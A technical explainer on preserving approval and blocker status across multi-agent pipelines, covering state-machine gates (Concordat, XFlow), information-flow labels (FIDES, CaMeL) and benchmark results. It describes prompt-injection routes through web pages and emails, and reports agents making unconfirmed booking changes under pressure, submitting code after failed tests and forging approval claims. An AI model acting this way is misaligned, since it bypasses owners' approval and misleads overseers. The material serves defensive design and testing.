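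The team then runs the pipeline with its normal prompts, models and length limits, but harmless stand-ins for the deployment and payment tools. It saves the text entering and leaving each hop, including summaries and stored memories that no person usually reads. For each hop, it records whether the status was preserved, weakened, lost while the claim it qualified remained, or lost along with that claim. For blockers, it also scores the four fields. It should score ordinary facts too, to tell a general loss of detail from a selective loss of status. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues limited handoffs to 25 words, GPT-5-mini's score for preserving markers fell from 0.95 to 0.69, while its score for facts stayed above 0.99.

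Exact-word searches and weak model judges can both misjudge whether a text has kept the status. A search for "UNVERIFIED" counts a faithful paraphrase as a loss. For Hu's Qwen2.5-7B memory component, such a search gave a loss rate of 88%, compared with 60% when scored by meaning. Weak model judges were worse. Qwen2.5-14B classified 163 memory notes as having lost the status, and Qwen2.5-7B classified none of them that way. GPT-4o-mini made the opposite mistake with the summaries, reporting about six times as many losses as the stronger judges.

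Strong model judges agreed well with each other in both studies, but they could still be wrong, and Hu had no human labels to compare them with. In the study by Sun and colleagues, five model judges agreed with one another 93% of the time on whether a handoff preserved the responsible authority, but their majority agreed with the study's main scoring method only 65% of the time. Before a team trusts an automated judge, it should have people label a sample of its own handoffs without knowing which version they are reading.

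Actions are easier to score, because software can compare the tool call with what the scenario permits. Chen and colleagues checked the same decisions with code and with a model. The code, which tested each decision against a list of requirements, caught 78.7% of the violations, and the model caught 59.0%. Reporting the record and action scores in a table like the one for the inbox experiment shows the cases where the record was damaged but the outcome was harmless. Replaying those cases with the status restored, and then with a different executor, helps to show whether the outcome depended on the handoff or on a cautious model.

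Even if none of 60 independent planted markers disappears, the true loss rate could be nearly 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Repeating one scenario 60 times provides much weaker evidence than running 60 different scenarios, because the repeats share the same wording. The test also covers only the failures its designers thought to plant, which is one reason live pipelines need audit sampling too.

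### From one hop to several

Suppose the test finds that a marker's status survives a hop with probability 0.85. If every hop is independent and equally reliable, about 61% of markers would keep their status through three hops (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.614), and about 20% would keep it through ten.

The multiplication is always valid if each factor is the probability that the status survives that hop, given that it survived the earlier ones. Using 0.85 for every hop is doubtful, because some markers are sturdier than others and make up a growing share of the survivors. If half the markers never disappear and the other half survive each hop with probability 0.70, the average for the first hop is still 0.85. But 67% survive three hops and 51% survive ten, compared with 61% and 20% if every hop used 0.85.

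Real summaries show a similar pattern. In the coding tasks that Salle and colleagues studied, the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the task's three rules, leaving 69%. If every summary had dropped the same share of the remaining rules, under 3% would have been left after the tenth, but about 36% were. This is partly because the average combines very different models. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.51 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing 2.73. Runs with ten summaries may also differ from shorter ones.

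Dependence between hops can also make the simple estimate too optimistic. A first summary might keep the billing question but soften it, making the next agent more likely to drop it. If survival falls to 0.75 at the second and third hops, only 48% of the markers get through. Losses can also be concentrated at one hop. More than seven in ten of the losses that Xu and colleagues located occurred at the first handoff. A team should therefore measure survival over the whole chain at its real length, and use per-hop rates to find where the losses occur.

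Much of the dependence arises because each agent summarises the previous agent's summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied chains of eight agents that learned the hidden rules of small text games and passed on notes of at most 300 characters. A correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 87% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 89% with GPT-6.1 Sol. With both models, a fact absent from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time, because each agent could add only what it had learned from its single game.

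Liu then let each writer consult the full record of earlier games while keeping the same length limit. On the ten games where each model's chains had lost the most, this recovered 82% of the lost performance for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Those notes contained rules that the agents had worked out, so the figures may not hold for approvals or blockers. The change is still simple to test with planted markers. If every agent in the column example can read the analyst's original draft, the coding agent may still find the billing question even if the planner leaves it out.

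## Defining the categories and the permitted changes between them

The team must decide what each category permits before it can state the correct result for every scenario in a planted-marker test. A state machine records that decision compactly by listing the possible states, the starting state and the moves allowed out of each state. Any move not on the list is forbidden, so the team doesn't have to anticipate every wrong move.

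*MarkovSim* (2026) describes a small example for agents that set up engineering simulations. The planning agent drafts or revises its plan in the ANALYSIS state. It moves to ASK_HUMAN when it needs information or a review, and returns to ANALYSIS with the engineer's reply. It moves to ACCEPT only when the engineer approves the plan, and the plan can go to the next phase only from ACCEPT.

### The table for the column example

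The column example needs more states because the work can reach production. The table gives the two meanings of "plan" separate categories and adds a category for abandoned work.

| Category | What it permits | Who may create it | Next category and evidence needed | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Reading, correcting, adding to it | Any agent | Proposed plan: numbered steps, with every open question listed as a blocker | Nothing; it is the lowest category |
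| Proposed plan | Reading, questioning, revising; no coding | Planner agent | Accepted plan: billing's confirmation that it does not read the column, and the owner's approval of this version | A request for changes or a newly found use of the column (to draft) |
| Accepted plan | Writing and testing scripts outside the shared code | The gate, after the owner's decision | Commit: a script that carries out one step of the plan and passes its tests | An edit to the plan or a new answer from billing (to proposed plan) |
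| Commit | Review, and submission for release | Coding agent, through the gate | Deployment: the owner's approval of this exact script for production, and completion of the previous release | An edit or failed test (to accepted plan); a new use of the column (to draft) |
| Deployment | Customers and other programs may rely on it | Release agent, through the gate | None; final | Nothing; a repair starts as a new draft |
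| Withdrawn | Reading for reference | The owner, at any point before deployment | None; final | Nothing; a new attempt starts as a new draft |

Each script in GitLab's three-release method goes through the commit and deployment rows separately. The owner's approval of the script that makes the application ignore the column does not cover the script that drops the column.

A gate can detect that the planner left out the billing question only if the analyst recorded it in a field that software can compare with the planner's list. If the question was only a sentence in the draft, the gate may miss the omission. Even then, the coding agent would have nothing to act on until billing had answered and the owner had approved.

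The evidence column should name things that software or a person can check. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a step counts as done only when the agent produces a valid receipt, such as a tool call whose output carries the current work-order number. The agent can't complete the step by saying it is done or by showing an old receipt again. Likewise, "passes its tests" in the table should mean a passing result from the test system for that script.

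A rule can approve a promotion in place of a person. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that turns company guidelines into working documents and scores them. It automatically approves documents that score 4.0 or above, sends those between 3.5 and 4.0 to a person, and blocks those below 3.5. These promotions are not silent reclassifications if the company has adopted the rule. But the score measures qualities such as coverage of the guidelines, tone and internal consistency. The column plan could score highly on similar measures even if billing still reads the column, so a promotion rule has to test the risk that the promotion creates.

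Something can be sent back either by changing its existing label or by creating a new version. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), which manages agents and not their work products, changes the label. A published agent becomes deprecated if its scores fall or its evaluation gets too old, and returns to draft after a critical failure such as a data breach. In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, the correction becomes a new version that starts as a draft, and existing versions never move back. Creating a new version suits work products better, because the record that the owner approved version 3 remains true after version 4 replaces it.

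### Checking the table for dead ends and shortcuts

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a programming library that enforces such tables on agents. It defines a protocol as

P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and F the set of final states. The relation δ gives the possible next states for each permitted combination of state and action. Before any agent runs, the library checks that:

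- at least one final state exists;
- final states allow no further actions;
- every permitted action leads to some state;
- the protocol can reach every state from the start;
- every state has a route to a final state.

The column table passes these checks, but it would also pass without the "withdrawn" row, because the library checks only whether a route exists, not whether anyone can supply the evidence it requires. If billing reads the column, nobody can truthfully supply the evidence for an accepted plan, and withdrawal is the only proper ending. Someone has to go through the table and check what happens when the evidence for each change can't be supplied.

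Shortcuts tend to appear when another team extends a working table. In Sikaroudi's example, a refund agent must verify the customer's identity, propose a refund and get a person's approval. A second developer creates a faster version with an `instant_refund` tool that leads straight to "refunded". The library rejects this version because the original protocol reaches that state only through the three steps. An "emergency release" from draft to deployment would fail in the same way. However, the library matches states by name, so it would accept a new state called "maintenance" in which a tool alters the production database. A person still has to check what each tool does.

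### Why one list of categories is not enough

The category table describes a route from draft to deployment. Several other properties of a work product can change without moving it along that route. These three versions of the column plan are equally complete:

| Property | Finished but unapproved | Approved but out of date | Approved for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Complete | Complete | Complete |
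| Approval | None | Owner approved version 3 | Owner approved version 3 |
| Sources | Code search, billing's written answer | Code search, billing's written answer | Code search, billing's written answer |
| Freshness | Current | Billing began reading the column after the approval | Current |
| Target environment | Production | Production | Test database |
| May agents act on it? | No | No | In the test database only |

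Trust in sources also varies independently of approval. An owner might approve a plan that relies on an unchecked forum post. The approval authorises the plan but does not make the post more reliable. Raising the post's trust label takes a separate authorised step, called endorsement in information-flow control.

A single list would need a category for every combination. With four stages of maturity, three approval states, two levels of source trust, two of freshness and three environments, that makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144 categories. Five separate fields need only 14 values in total. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, also uses separate fields. Its *Pod Conditions* explains that a group of containers can be running but not yet ready for traffic, so the system tracks readiness and other conditions separately from the overall phase.

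The gate then derives permission from the fields:

may act = complete AND approved for this version and environment AND sources trusted enough AND current

*ACM* keeps four separate states for agent configurations, such as prompts and workflows. These are lifecycle, quality, completeness of evidence and the impact of other changes. It computes a fifth state, eligibility for use, from these four, using a formula that each organisation supplies for itself.

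To tell whether work products are still fresh, the system needs a record of what each one depends on. In Rosen and Rosen's example of a telehealth policy memo, a new requirement that the first year be budget-neutral replaces the old decision criteria. The system has to rebuild the implementation plan, recommendation and memo, which depended on those criteria, but it can keep the evidence digest. *ACM* adds that dependencies differ in importance. A change to a dependency can block the work products that rely on it, trigger a warning, or only be recorded. In the column example, a new answer from billing should block the plan, but a new formatting guide should not.

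### What a compiler can check

In programming languages, this kind of rule is called typestate. *Typestate* (Strom and Yemini, 1986) presents it as a refinement of the data type. An object's type determines which operations a program may ever perform on it, and its typestate determines which of those the program may perform in the current context. *Extending Typestate Checking Using Conditional Liveness Analysis* (Strom and Yellin, 1993) gives the example of a file, which a program must open before reading.

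Strom's earlier paper, *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security*, shows how the check works in NIL, an IBM language from the early 1980s. A NIL program must allocate a message, fill in all its fields and then send it. Before the program runs, the compiler determines the message's state after each statement. It rejects a program that sends a partly filled message or reads one it has already sent. Where two branches of the program meet, the message must be in the same state on both.

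This strictness rules out some programs that would never have failed. Strom and Yellin point out that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it sets each variable before using it. The compiler therefore uses an approximation and rejects any program for which it cannot guarantee this. A gate should likewise reject a work product whose label is missing or contradictory.

The compiler can make its guarantee because the program's text determines every path that execution can take, but nothing comparable determines a language model's next action. NIL also prevents two variables from referring to the same message, so a sender can't access a message after sending it. Agents, however, constantly copy text. After the planner rewrites the analyst's draft, the procedure exists in the draft, the plan and perhaps a stored memory, and withdrawing one copy leaves the others usable.

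A compiler can still check the conventional code around the models. A developer can write the migration function so that it accepts only an "approved script" object, which only the gate can create. The compiler will then reject any code that passes plain text to the function. But it cannot check whether the owner approved the contents, or stop an agent with direct database access from running the same commands without calling the function.

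Sikaroudi therefore enforces the protocol while the agent runs. On each turn, the model receives only the tools that the current state allows, and the library rejects any other call before it takes effect. The test used 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. Sikaroudi instructed the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked for this confirmation.

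| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Sikaroudi acknowledges that the zeros were guaranteed, because the gate and the score used the same test for a "yes". The standard agent's failures and the restriction's small effect on the number of tasks passed are more informative (neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant). With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule. Under pressure, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with unconfirmed changes in the first set of Haiku runs, because the bookings ended up as expected.

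The Concordat agent also failed some tasks that the standard agent passed. In 11 of 13 such runs with Haiku, it gave up and transferred the customer to a person. A table should therefore state what an agent may do while it waits, as the fallback field of a blocker does.

### How XFlow moves a value from proposed to committed

Concordat controls which tools an agent may use. *XFlow* controls which of an agent's outputs other agents may rely on. It stores each shared value in a typed cell, which it calls a symbol. A source policy states who may propose a value for the cell, and a commit policy states what must happen before others can rely on it. Cells for the column example might look like this in its notation:

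```
symbols:
  billing_answer:
    type: string
    source_policy: tool_or_human
    commit_policy: requires_human
  migration_script:
    type: string
    source_policy: coder_only
    commit_policy: requires_human
  ready_to_run:
    type: bool
    role: derived
    from: [billing_answer, migration_script]
```

Before any model runs, XFlow compiles the workflow and checks its structure. Every cell and stage that the workflow mentions must exist, and each agent may write only to the cells that its stage and the source policies allow. A value then goes through these steps:

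1. The cell starts as UNKNOWN. An agent ends its turn with a structured event, such as a tool call or a returned value. XFlow keeps the agent's free text for later inspection, but the text cannot change any cell.
2. XFlow matches the returned value to a cell and checks the source policy. If the agent may write there, the value becomes PROPOSED.
3. XFlow checks that the value has the declared form. If it does, it becomes VALIDATED; otherwise it becomes INVALID.
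4. If the commit policy is automatic, the value becomes COMMITTED. If the policy requires a person, the value waits as PENDING_HUMAN. Approval commits it, and refusal makes it INVALID.
5. When a committed value changes, XFlow marks the derived values that depend on it as stale and recomputes them.

Under these policies, the planner cannot fill in `billing_answer`, even if it writes a confident answer. The coding agent can propose a script, but the release agent cannot treat the script as committed while the owner is still deciding. If one update in a batch fails its check, XFlow applies none of the batch, so other agents never work from a half-finished change.

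Freshness is separate from these states, because a committed value can be out of date. Software can recompute `ready_to_run` after billing changes its answer, but not the owner's judgement. The workflow's author should therefore make deployment conditional on current inputs and have the workflow send the script back to the owner when an input changes. XFlow's rules can express the condition on deployment.

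### What XFlow's benchmarks measure

The test closest to unapproved promotion used τ³-bench, a later version of Sikaroudi's benchmark. It compared a baseline agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with the same agent wrapped in XFlow. The researchers measured how often each version completed the task and how often it complied with the task's policies.

| Model and domain | Complied: baseline | Complied: XFlow | Task success: baseline | Task success: XFlow |
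|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, retail | 96.5% | 100.0% | 65.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 91.8% | 100.0% | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, telecom | 77.2% | 82.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, retail | 95.6% | 99.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, airline | 87.8% | 93.9% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telecom | 63.7% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |

Compliance rose in all six comparisons, with little effect on task success. The largest gain came from an agent that had completed 99.1% of its tasks while breaking a policy in more than a third of them. Even with XFlow, Qwen3.5-9B broke a policy in more than one in six telecom runs.

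These policies include eligibility rules, refund conditions and required disclosures as well as confirmations, so the scores measure reliability in general. In one example that does concern authorisation, a baseline agent asked a customer to confirm a passenger's date of birth, got a "yes" and changed the name on the booking. The researchers counted this as a violation because the customer had confirmed the date of birth, not the name change. Yet the same reply told the agent to "just update the name", which many people would accept as consent, so the score depends on how strictly the researchers define approval.

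The other two benchmarks are less relevant to the question. On CorpusQA, which tests answers drawn from very long document collections, adding XFlow to an existing retrieval system raised accuracy from 59.3% to 61.7% with Qwen3.5-9B and from 74.8% to 75.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, XFlow raised the share a coding agent solved from 77.4% to 79.8%. In one of those problems, the baseline agent submitted a code change after its own test had failed. XFlow acted as a promotion gate by withholding the submission until a test passed. The revised change was correct, although the agent also benefited from feedback and another attempt.

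None of the three benchmarks measures how often a planted unapproved draft becomes committed, or compares XFlow with and without its human gate. The design gives good reason to expect fewer unapproved promotions, but these results do not measure the reduction.

### Hard cases for the table

If the planner returns a well-formed record containing `status: approved`, a format check will accept it, because "approved" is a permitted value. XFlow's developers acknowledge that such checks establish only that a value has the right form, not that it is true. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) therefore treats the format check as an early stage of verification. The verifier then checks the authority's scope, underlying policy, expiry and current status. The simplest protection is to leave the approval field out of anything an agent can write and have the gate fill it in from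 the owner's recorded decision.

In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) tested a stricter version of this rule for messages between agents. Each claim, such as "a person approved this refund", must come with log records that the sending agent cannot write. The receiver classifies the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and a claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven. Of the 712 false messages in the benchmark, this system accepted 10. Plain A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepted all 712 because it cannot check such claims. All 10 errors involved outdated evidence: the tests had passed, but the code had then changed and the tests had failed. The receiver therefore also needs to check that genuine records are still current.

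The names agents choose can also mislead. In Ghosh's example, a person approves a tool call that the agent has named `refund-81-approved`, but the call only reads a file, so the approval does not cover a refund. Standard status names can also be vague. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), a case study of nuclear licensing, had to redefine A2A's general "auth-required" state to mean that an authorised person must sign. Without that signature, an agent's draft request to a licence applicant cannot become a formal request, which would start the legal deadline for a reply.

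The column plan might include the finished database commands so that the owner can read them, but an agent with a database connection could run them, whatever the plan's label. An executable script like this should be a separate work product with its own category, and the plan should refer to its exact version. This fits Rosen and Rosen's advice to separate anything that others are likely to use, review or revise on its own. The pipeline also has to withhold the migration tool, and any general command line that could replace it, until the script reaches the right category. The owner's approval of the plan covers the script only if the approval record names that version.

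In many companies, merging a change into the main code also deploys it. The table then allows promotion from commit to deployment without evidence, so anyone allowed to merge can in effect deploy. In practice, a work product belongs to the most consequential category it can reach without passing another gate. The release agent in the original example ran any committed migration it found, so the coding agent's commit was equivalent to a deployment. The team can require the deployment evidence before the merge or add a gate between the merge and the deployment. GitHub's branch protection can require approval of the code change, but *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that it does not tie that approval to the evidence the reviewer saw.

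A summary can mix categories. A weekly report might cover the accepted column plan, a draft for another table and a script already in production. It works better to treat the report as a new draft, and have software insert each item's label and a link to the stored original, than to give the whole report one item's category. The highest category would promote the draft, and the lowest would leave readers unable to tell which plan the owner had accepted. With separate labels and links, an agent must open the version the owner approved before carrying out the column plan, because nobody approved the report's paraphrase of it. Although the report does not take on the permissions of the items it covers, it should list every blocker that still applies to them.

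### How many categories to have

Each extra category adds a promotion that someone must define and perhaps approve. More approval requests give people more reason to skim what they approve. XFlow's developers acknowledge that dividing a workflow into stages takes work up front and can be difficult for exploratory tasks. Rosen and Rosen warn that very fine divisions create clutter and constant small changes of state, while very coarse ones hide work that people need to inspect.

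*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) deliberately limits its task lifecycle to the changes that other participants need to see and later replay, and leaves finer distinctions to each organisation's own software. As a result, a draft answer and a decision are both "artefacts" that a task can produce, and the organisation has to supply the rule that separates them.

Too few categories make permissions broader than intended. Sikaroudi's airline protocol had only two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". Any customer message containing "yes", even "yes, but not that one", made every booking-change tool available until the customer's next message. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. Tying the confirmation to one specific change would limit the permission to that change without adding a state for each kind of booking.

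Two categories need separate rows if they differ in what they permit, who may create them, what evidence they need or what sends them back. Proposed and accepted plans differ in all four respects, but a first draft and a revised draft differ in none, so a version number is enough to distinguish the drafts. A difference only in the target environment or the age of the evidence should be recorded in a field that the gate checks. A pipeline that writes internal reports might need only "draft" and "published", provided no other agent acts on what it publishes.

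## Tracking trust labels through language models with information-flow control

A gate needs to check both a work product's category and how far its sources can be trusted. The level of trust is easy to record for a file that one person wrote, but harder for a plan that a language model composed after reading a request, some code and a web page. Information-flow control, a branch of computer security, derives trust labels from what went into a piece of data, without evaluating the data itself.

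### The rule for combining labels

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) arranged security labels in a lattice, where some labels rank above others and any two have a "join", the lowest label that ranks at or above both. Data may flow only to a place with the same label or a higher one. Public ranks below secret, so a report that draws on one public and one secret document is labeled secret.

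Kenneth Biba's integrity model (1977) applied similar reasoning to trustworthiness. In its strict version, a trusted process may not read less trusted data. A looser version lets the process read the data but lowers the process's trust level to match. Most label tracking for agents resembles the looser version, treating everything an agent writes after reading an untrusted page as untrusted.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, rank trusted (T) below untrusted (U), so that moving up the lattice always means more restriction. With ⊔ as the symbol for a join, the rule is:

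label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n)

Therefore, T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. Some other papers call trusted data "high" and untrusted data "low", which reverses the names, but combining the two still gives untrusted data.

The strictest goal in information-flow control is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer formalised in 1982. For integrity, it means that changing an untrusted input can never change a trusted output. *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference (Technical Report)* (Ren, Acay and Myers, 2025) calls it too restrictive in practice. An agent that fixes a bug because a member of the public reported it violates noninterference.

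Myers and Liskov's decentralised labels (1997) removed the need for a central authority that everyone trusts. Each label lists the data's owners and the readers each owner permits, and an owner can relax only the restrictions they set. Agent systems often use a simpler version, in which a label is a set of people. When two sources are combined, only people who could read both are allowed to read the result, and anyone who could have written either may have influenced it.

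### The label of the column plan

Suppose the planner in the column example uses the database owner's request and a web page about removing columns safely. L and H stand for low and high confidentiality.

| Text | Integrity | Confidentiality | Who may have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | T | H | The owner | The owner and the database team |
| Web page | U | L | Anyone | Anyone |
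| Plan | T ⊔ U = U | H ⊔ L = H | Anyone | The owner and the database team |

The plan is both untrusted and confidential, although neither source was both. It should not control a tool that accepts only trusted instructions, and nobody should post it on a public forum. The label would be the same even if the page were accurate or the planner had ignored it after reading it, because the label depends only on what the planner read.

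### Endorsement and the conditions on it

If labels could only become more restrictive, nothing from the web page could reach production. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than something that influenced it. A database engineer could check the page's procedure against the official documentation and then endorse it, changing its label from U to T. The equivalent for secrecy is declassification, such as publishing a figure from a confidential report.

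Endorsement is the formal counterpart of promotion, but it raises trust in data instead of changing a category. Each permits a use that the default rule forbids and requires a deliberate step by someone authorized to take it.

An exception is unsafe if an attacker can control the process that triggers it. Robust declassification requires that an attacker who interferes with a system learns no more than one who only watches. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives a one-line program that violates this condition, p := u × s, where p is public, u is untrusted and s is secret. While u is 0, an observer learns nothing about s, but an attacker who can change u to 1 can read s directly from p. In an agent pipeline, enforcing the condition would prevent a web page from causing an agent to attach the customer table's structure to a public bug report,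 even if the agent is allowed to publish technical details when the owner asks.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* turns this condition into a policy for posting to a Teams channel. The policy allows a message if the agent composed the tool call in a trusted context, or if everyone in the channel already has permission to read the content. Otherwise, a person decides whether to send it.

Transparent endorsement protects the other kind of exception by forbidding the pipeline from raising trust in a value that its supplier could not have read. Suppose the web page advises readers to "drop whichever column holds the old rates", and the planner looks up the private table structure and fills in `legacy_rate`. The page's author has helped produce a command that names a column they have never heard of, so transparent endorsement forbids the pipeline from marking that command as trusted.

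Nonmalleable information flow combines the two conditions. To check it, Ren and colleagues use a conservative rule that data must be at least as trusted as it is secret before anyone declassifies or endorses it. The column plan fails because it is secret and untrusted, so nobody could publish or endorse it as it stands. If the engineer endorses the public web page before the planner reads it, the plan's label is (T, H) ⊔ (T, L) = (T, H), which satisfies the rule. A pipeline should therefore have outside material reviewed before an agent mixes it with private data.

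Neither condition requires the person who endorses a plan to have seen everything relevant. An owner who approves a version that omits the billing note satisfies both, as long as no outsider influenced it.

### How FIDES applies labels to an agent

A conventional program's text shows which inputs affect which outputs. A language model mixes everything it reads, so Costa and colleagues put the tracking around the model instead. Their system, FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), gives each model response the combined label of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. To keep one web page from making the whole conversation untrusted, FIDES also hides some data from the planner, the component that chooses which tools to call. In the column example, it would work like this:

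1. The planner calls a search tool. The tool returns a web page with a label on each field, so the body can be untrusted while the retrieval date is trusted.
2. FIDES compares each label with the conversation's label. Showing the body would make the conversation untrusted, so FIDES stores the body in a variable and shows the planner only a name such as `#search_0.body`.
3. The planner needs to know whether the page describes a method that locks the table. It sends this question and the variable to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. The planner can restrict the answer to yes or no.
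4. The answer goes into a new variable. If the planner inspects it, the conversation takes on a label that records both the untrusted source and the narrow form of the answer.
5. When the planner requests a tool call, a policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments before anything runs.

The planner can also pass a variable to a tool without reading it. For example, if it is asked to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planner has the quarantined model write the summary into a variable, then calls the messaging tool with that variable's name, so no email influences the choice of tool or recipient. A malicious email could still make the summary empty or false, unless the policy requires the message itself to be trusted.

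Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A consequential call may proceed only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Data may go out through a channel only if all its recipients there are allowed to read it. The engine applies the policies with ordinary code, so persuasive text cannot overturn a refusal.

Restricting the form of an answer is a limited kind of endorsement. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes/no values lowest, choices from a fixed list next, and free text highest. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three bits, which is too little to hold an injected instruction. A policy may therefore let such an answer influence a consequential action even though its source is untrusted.

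A one-bit answer can still be false. If the planner asks whether any other system reads the column, and the answer comes from an untrusted page, a false "no" removes the only blocker in the example. Narrow answers are safest when either answer leads to an acceptable action.

Even when the policies work, FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference that covers data moving directly from one place to another. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would in effect ban any publicly visible tool call after the agent might have read a secret.

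### What the FIDES tests measured

The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With policy checks on, no attacks succeeded against either planner.

The zero is partly due to how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so every attack arrived in a field that already had the right label. The result shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but not how often a team would label its own data correctly.

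The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each planner completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic planner with the same protection, but 34 points fewer than the unprotected planner. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and current ones might narrow the gap further.

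Some of the loss would remain even with a perfect model. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. The same rule would stop a coding agent from carrying out a plan in an untrusted file, so someone needs to endorse the plan first. The tested version also omitted the restriction on answer types, so the benchmark doesn't show how well yes/no extraction works.

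*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which separates the planner from untrusted data more strictly than FIDES does. One model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks policies before tool calls, while a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. A web page can therefore supply values to the program but not add steps to it. FIDES chooses each step as it goes, so it more easily handles tasks where the right step depends on what the agent finds.

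### The version in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature, which was available only for Python in mid-2026. A developer turns it on with one configuration object, then specifies whether each sensitive tool accepts untrusted context and how confidential the data it sends may be. By default, the software hides untrusted results in variables and blocks calls that break a policy. It can instead ask a person to approve those calls, or track labels without blocking anything, which lets a team test a configuration before enforcing it.

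Two settings need care. An unlabelled tool result counts as untrusted and public, which is cautious for integrity but permissive for confidentiality. If a developer forgot to label a tool that returns private records, those records could pass a check meant to prevent leaks. A developer can also declare the integrity of everything a tool returns, which overrides the combined label of the tool's inputs. Microsoft intends this for tools that fetch data. If a developer wrapped the planner agent as a tool and declared its output trusted, the label would no longer show the web page's influence, even though nobody had decided to endorse it.

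Microsoft also says that approval requests show the tool and the label that caused the problem, but not the full reasoning. It also says that the quarantined model can answer only one question at a time, without a follow-up. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool has similar experimental support, with built-in policies for only some of the tools on GitHub's own server.

### Label creep and the attempts to reduce it

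Under the basic rule, a single untrusted input makes everything after it untrusted. This is called label creep, and the label is of little use to a gate once nearly every work product carries it. If one document in 20 is untrusted, an agent that reads 20 documents at random has a 64% chance of reading at least one untrusted document (1 − 0.95²⁰). Microsoft acknowledges that in its Agent Framework, one untrusted issue affects the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly drops it from the context.

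*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping only the labels of documents that the answer needed. The system generates an answer from all the documents, then tests whether the model would be almost as likely to produce the same answer from only the trusted ones. If so, it discards the original, generates a new answer from the trusted documents alone and labels that one trusted. This label is correct even if an attacker makes the test give the wrong result, because the system generated the new answer without the untrusted documents.

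In 20 agent conversations where a better label was possible, the system found it in 17 with a small Llama 2 model and in 19 with a large one. These models are now obsolete, but the guarantee does not depend on them because it comes from the regeneration step. The method does not ensure that the answer reflects everything the agent found. An attacker can also add distracting documents that keep the label from improving.

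The method allows a trusted source to endorse a claim by repeating it. If an administrator confirms a command that first appeared on an unknown website, the system can generate the answer from the administrator's message alone. This is reasonable if the administrator checked the command, but the label also improves if a colleague pastes the web page into the company wiki without anyone checking the command. This is similar to the circular validation that Romanchuk and Bondar describe.

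*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a screener to pick the parts of the conversation that matter for the next step. The screener is either another language model or a small network that examines the model's attention, a measure of which inputs affect which outputs. RTBAS joins the labels of the selected parts and masks everything whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. The model then chooses its next action based on what remains. If the action would still break a policy, RTBAS asks the user.

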